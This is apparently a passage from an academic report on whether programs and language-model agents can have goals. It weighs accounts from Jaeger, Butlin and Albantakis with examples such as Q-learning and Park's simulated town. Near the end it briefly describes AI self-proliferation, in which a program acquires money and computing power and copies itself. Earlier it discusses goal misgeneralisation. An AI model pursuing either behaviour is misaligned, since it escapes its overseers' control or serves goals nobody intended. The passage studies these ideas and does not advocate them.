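Mutual dependence by itself does not prevent computation. For example, if *x* = 1 + *y*/2 and *y* = 1 + *x*/2, a program that starts with both at 0 and repeatedly applies the two rules gets 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. These equations have a fixed list of variables, whereas the argument by Jaeger and colleagues needs the stronger claim that nobody could list an organism's possible actions and affordances in advance.

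That claim is plausible, but it may not distinguish organisms from programs. A camera gives a program a fixed set of numbers, yet those numbers can record situations that no programmer thought of. A bacterium also has a limited set of receptors. The program and the bacterium both have to deal with an open-ended world through a restricted range of signals.

Language models have also made the third premise less persuasive as a guide to what programs can do. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) recall that sceptics once thought open conversation and common sense were beyond computers, because nobody could reduce them to explicit rules. Language models now manage both well enough to have ended that consensus, though Barandiaran and Almendros deny that the models are agents. Jaeger and colleagues could say that the models only imitate an ability to pick out what is relevant.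 But they conclude that no algorithm can capture this ability completely, and an incomplete version might be enough for having goals, since bacteria also pick out what is relevant very imperfectly.

The argument also can't independently establish that programs lack goals. Jaeger and colleagues hold that nothing is relevant to a system that does not want anything, and that real motivation comes from being precarious. They therefore use algorithms' lack of intrinsic goals to explain why algorithms never face the problem of relevance. Someone who thinks programs can have goals will reject that premise.

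### Training as a source of goals

Jaeger sees training as an indirect way of imposing a goal. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks training can create one because, like natural selection, it keeps what has had the right effects. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that any training from feedback can give functions to features of a system, but only some kinds give the whole system a goal.

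One of his examples is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learnt by supervised learning, in which a training program compares each answer with the correct one and adjusts the network to make the correct answer more likely. AlexNet's function is to classify images, much as a heart's function is to pump blood. But its answer to one image does not affect which image comes next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of something later.

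In reinforcement learning, a program's actions change its situation, and the feedback is a numerical reward instead of a correct answer. An action may earn nothing at once but lead to a large reward later. A method called Q-learning deals with this by adjusting its estimate of an action's value in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the immediate reward. *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action in it, and *γ* reduces the value of later rewards.

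Suppose a program can turn left for a reward of 1, which ends the game, or turn right for no reward and then open a door for a reward of 10. All its estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and it makes each adjustment in full. When it first opens the door, the adjustment is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. The next time it turns right, the adjustment is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which raises its estimate for turning right to 9, compared with at most 1 for turning left. From then on it turns right because of what that leads to, and for Butlin this sensitivity to later results gives the program a goal. Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that programs that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead may even act for reasons.

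Jaeger would object that the designers chose the reward, but a rat does not choose what it finds rewarding either. He could add that food keeps the rat alive, whereas points in a game do not maintain the program. Reward does help to preserve the program's habits of action, but not the computer it runs on. Whether this difference matters depends on whether goals require self-maintenance, which is the original disagreement.

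On Butlin's account, whether a system has goals depends on its history, so a program keeps its goals after its engineers stop it from learning. A second program trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's every move would have no goals. Butlin accepts this, as he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. This raises the same difficulty as the bacterium with no history, because the two programs would respond alike to any change of circumstances. The account would presumably also deny goals to a bacterium that inherits its responses and never learns, while attributing them to a program that plays Atari games.

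A system's training and its later behaviour can also suggest different goals. Suppose a program learns to find the exit of a maze, where a green lamp always hangs over the exit. An experimenter then moves the lamp, and the program finds its way round several obstacles to reach it. Fourie mentions this kind of failure, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The system stays competent but pursues something other than what training rewarded. On Butlin's account, the program has presumably made a mistake, because reaching the exit earned the reward. On a behavioural account, its goal is to reach the lamp. This is the same problem as the torpedo and the decoy, and here the behavioural description better predicts where the program will go.

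### Two evolved networks that do the same job

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compares systems that perform equally well but differ internally. The animats are simulated creatures, each controlled by a network of at most eight elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Blocks fall towards an animat one at a time, and it moves left or right to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. The networks started with no connections and evolved through mutation and selection for 60,000 generations.

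In 13 of 50 runs, the animats ended up doing the task perfectly. Six of these 13 had evolved networks with feedback, while in the other seven signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors. Albantakis examined one network of each kind. She concluded that only the network with feedback, whose hidden elements affected each other, contained a causally autonomous entity, and so something for which a goal could be meaningful.

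This verdict depends on integrated information theory, which treats a state as causal information only if it makes a difference to other parts of a system. To measure that difference, one compares what a part's present state implies about the system's past and future with what one would expect if every state were equally likely. For example, an AND gate switches on only if both of its inputs were on. Of the four possible input combinations, only one could have preceded the gate being on, while three could have preceded it being off.

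In the theory, Φ is the amount of this information lost when the system is divided in whichever way loses the least. If every part affects and is affected by the rest, Φ is greater than 0. In a one-way network, at least one part receives nothing from the others, so Φ is 0. According to the theory, a set of elements is a single entity, with a boundary that no observer chose, if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set.

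One can accept the experiment and still reject this theory. Albantakis acknowledges that a one-way network with enough elements and time could in principle do any task, so no test of behaviour could reveal the difference she considers decisive. Under the selected-effect theory, both networks have the function of catching small blocks, but under the organisational account, neither has a goal of its own because neither makes its own elements.

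The theory also does not identify a goal, though integration might settle whether there is a single thing that could have one. The autonomous part of the second animat has only two elements, which Albantakis thinks could distinguish at best something like "same" from "different". That is much less than the goal of catching small blocks, which describes the rule she used to select the animats.

Animats evolved more integrated networks in a harder task, where they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. Feedback is a compact way of storing memories. This explains why selection would favour integration, but it does not show that integration makes a goal real.

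### Applying the accounts to a language-model agent

*Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to whether a system is an agent. Researchers who take the behavioural approach ask whether the system's behaviour makes sense only as action, while those who take the architectural approach study clear cases of agents to find the internal organisation that makes action possible. Wong classes accounts based on life as architectural. This report treats them separately from other architectural accounts because a program might have the organisation needed for planning without being alive or maintaining itself. The architectural approach also risks making anything that organisms share seem necessary for agency, if all the clear cases are organisms.

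A language agent is a language model with additional software that lets it act over time. In an example by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023), 25 characters lived in a simulated town. At each step, the software gave the model a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, and prompted it for the character's next action. The software then carried out that action and stored what happened as new memories. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event.

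By a behavioural standard, an agent that invites guests to a party at a café looks like it is pursuing a goal, since nobody programmed the individual steps. To test this, an experimenter would have to interfere, for instance by closing the café on the day of the party. The agent would pass if it found another place and went on inviting guests. The experimenter could then score the supposed goal with a measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

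Such agents are probably less steady than a successful run suggests. A change of wording that would make no difference to a person can change a language model's answer. Barandiaran and Almendros cite a 2023 warning by Burnell and colleagues that average test scores can conceal unpredictable failures, and work by Zhou and colleagues (2024) suggesting that larger models' errors may be harder to predict. They also report that by 2025, tools and longer computation had raised scores considerably. Higher scores show greater competence, but a competent agent can still drop its assigned goal partway through a task. Any judgement based on behaviour therefore has to be about a particular agent pursuing a particular goal under a given range of disturbances.

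Butlin's architectural condition gives more definite answers. In 2022 he denied that basic language models are agents, because their outputs during training do not affect what they receive next. The slides on wellbeing summarise his later verdicts:

| System | Is it an agent? |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot without further training | Borderline, depending on how systematically it learns within a conversation |
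| Chatbot with reinforcement learning | Yes, though its training covers single replies and not whole conversations |
| Park and colleagues' characters | Yes, because memory and reflection help them select useful actions |
| Reflexion, an agent that evaluates its own attempts | Clearly yes |

Butlin does not conclude that these agents want anything. He draws on the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on every radio he finds but sees nothing good in doing so. A state drives the man's behaviour, but it is unconnected to everything else he cares about. Butlin thinks that desires normally develop together, through processes that tend to make them coherent. The goals of Park's characters did not develop this way, because designers fixed them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that these goals, unlike a mere compulsion, guide reasoning about how to achieve them. Their dispute is about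 desire, so a system could fail Butlin's further conditions for desire and still have a goal in his thinner sense.

Accounts based on life give the least favourable verdict. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails two conditions for autonomous agency and partly fails another:

- individuality, because its own activity neither produces it nor even directly affects it;
- normativity, because it does not generate its own goals or standards;
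- interactional asymmetry, because it is not the source that starts and sustains its exchanges with its surroundings.

The software around a language agent weakens some of these points. The agent's actions change its stored memories, which affect what it does later, and it can take many steps without a new request. But it does not make or repair the things it runs on. If it stops working towards the party, neither its memory nor its computer decays any faster. On the organisational account, the party is therefore not the agent's own goal, however reliably the agent pursues it.

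### Machines that rebuild themselves

A machine that repaired and rebuilt itself would meet the condition that Jaeger says algorithms fail. Like Nicholson, he ties life to organisation rather than material, so being made of metal or silicon would not disqualify such a machine. He still expects any artificial general intelligence to come from a biological laboratory, because ordinary computers separate software from hardware.

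A machine that repaired itself could still have some goals that were not its own. If a robot collected plastic from a harbour and rebuilt its worn parts from metal it found on the seabed, then on the organisational account finding metal would be the robot's own goal, but collecting plastic would still be its owner's. If it made its new parts from the plastic, collecting plastic would become its own goal, even though an engineer designed it to do so. For Butlin, the answer depends on whether the robot learnt to collect plastic for the sake of later rewards, not on whether it rebuilds itself.

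Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, attribute goals to simple machines, as Levin and Resnik do. They recommend continuous rebuilding because it makes systems better at coping with change. When experimenters gave tadpoles eyes on their tails, the eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. Pezzulo and Levin think such flexibility arises partly because living tissue constantly has to adjust to changes in its own parts. On their view, rebuilding itself might help a machine pursue its goals more reliably, but a machine can have goals without doing so.

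Nobody has yet built a machine that makes and replaces all its own parts from raw materials. Katla and colleagues' polymer vesicles can reproduce, but they probably cannot adjust their behaviour to reach an end. Language agents can adjust their behaviour in this way but cannot reproduce. AI researchers study whether a program could acquire money and computing power and copy itself to new computers, which Fourie calls self-proliferation. Such a program would do far more to keep itself going than Park's characters do, but, like a virus, it would rely on machinery it could not make. To come closer to what a cell does, it would have to control the mines, factories and power stations needed to make its computers, and use them to replace the computers as they wore out.
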